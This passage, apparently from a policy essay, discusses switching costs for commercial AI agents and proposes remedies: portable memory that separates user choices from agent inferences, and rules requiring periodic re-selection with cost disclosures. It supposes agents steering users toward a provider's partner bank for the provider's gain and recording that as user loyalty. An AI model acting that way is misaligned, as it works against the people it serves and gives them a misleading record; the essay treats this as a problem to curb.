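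Most people will probably keep using a commercial agent, so it matters how easily they can leave it. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent's knowledge of its user, built up over years, will make it hard to replace. Portable memory and settings would reduce this problem. In the earlier calculation, steering could take $240 a year from users before they left. If portability cut the cost of replacing an agent from $60 a year to $15, that amount would fall to $60. Users who notice none of the steering would be no better off.

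A copied memory could also carry the old agent's steering over to the new agent. If the old agent kept choosing a partner bank, its notes may describe the couple as loyal customers of that bank. The file should therefore separate what the couple chose from what the agent inferred or did on its own.

A rule could require people to choose their agent again every year or two, so that it reaches users who notice nothing. The agent would show what it had cost them, what its provider had earned from others, and the best offers it had rejected. Einav and colleagues estimated that requiring subscribers to renew actively every six months would cut sellers' extra revenue from inattention by almost half. This suggests that a similar rule could have a real effect on agents too. If people ignore the request, their agent should keep paying for essentials such as insurance, but lose its authority to buy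 anything new or move money until they reply.
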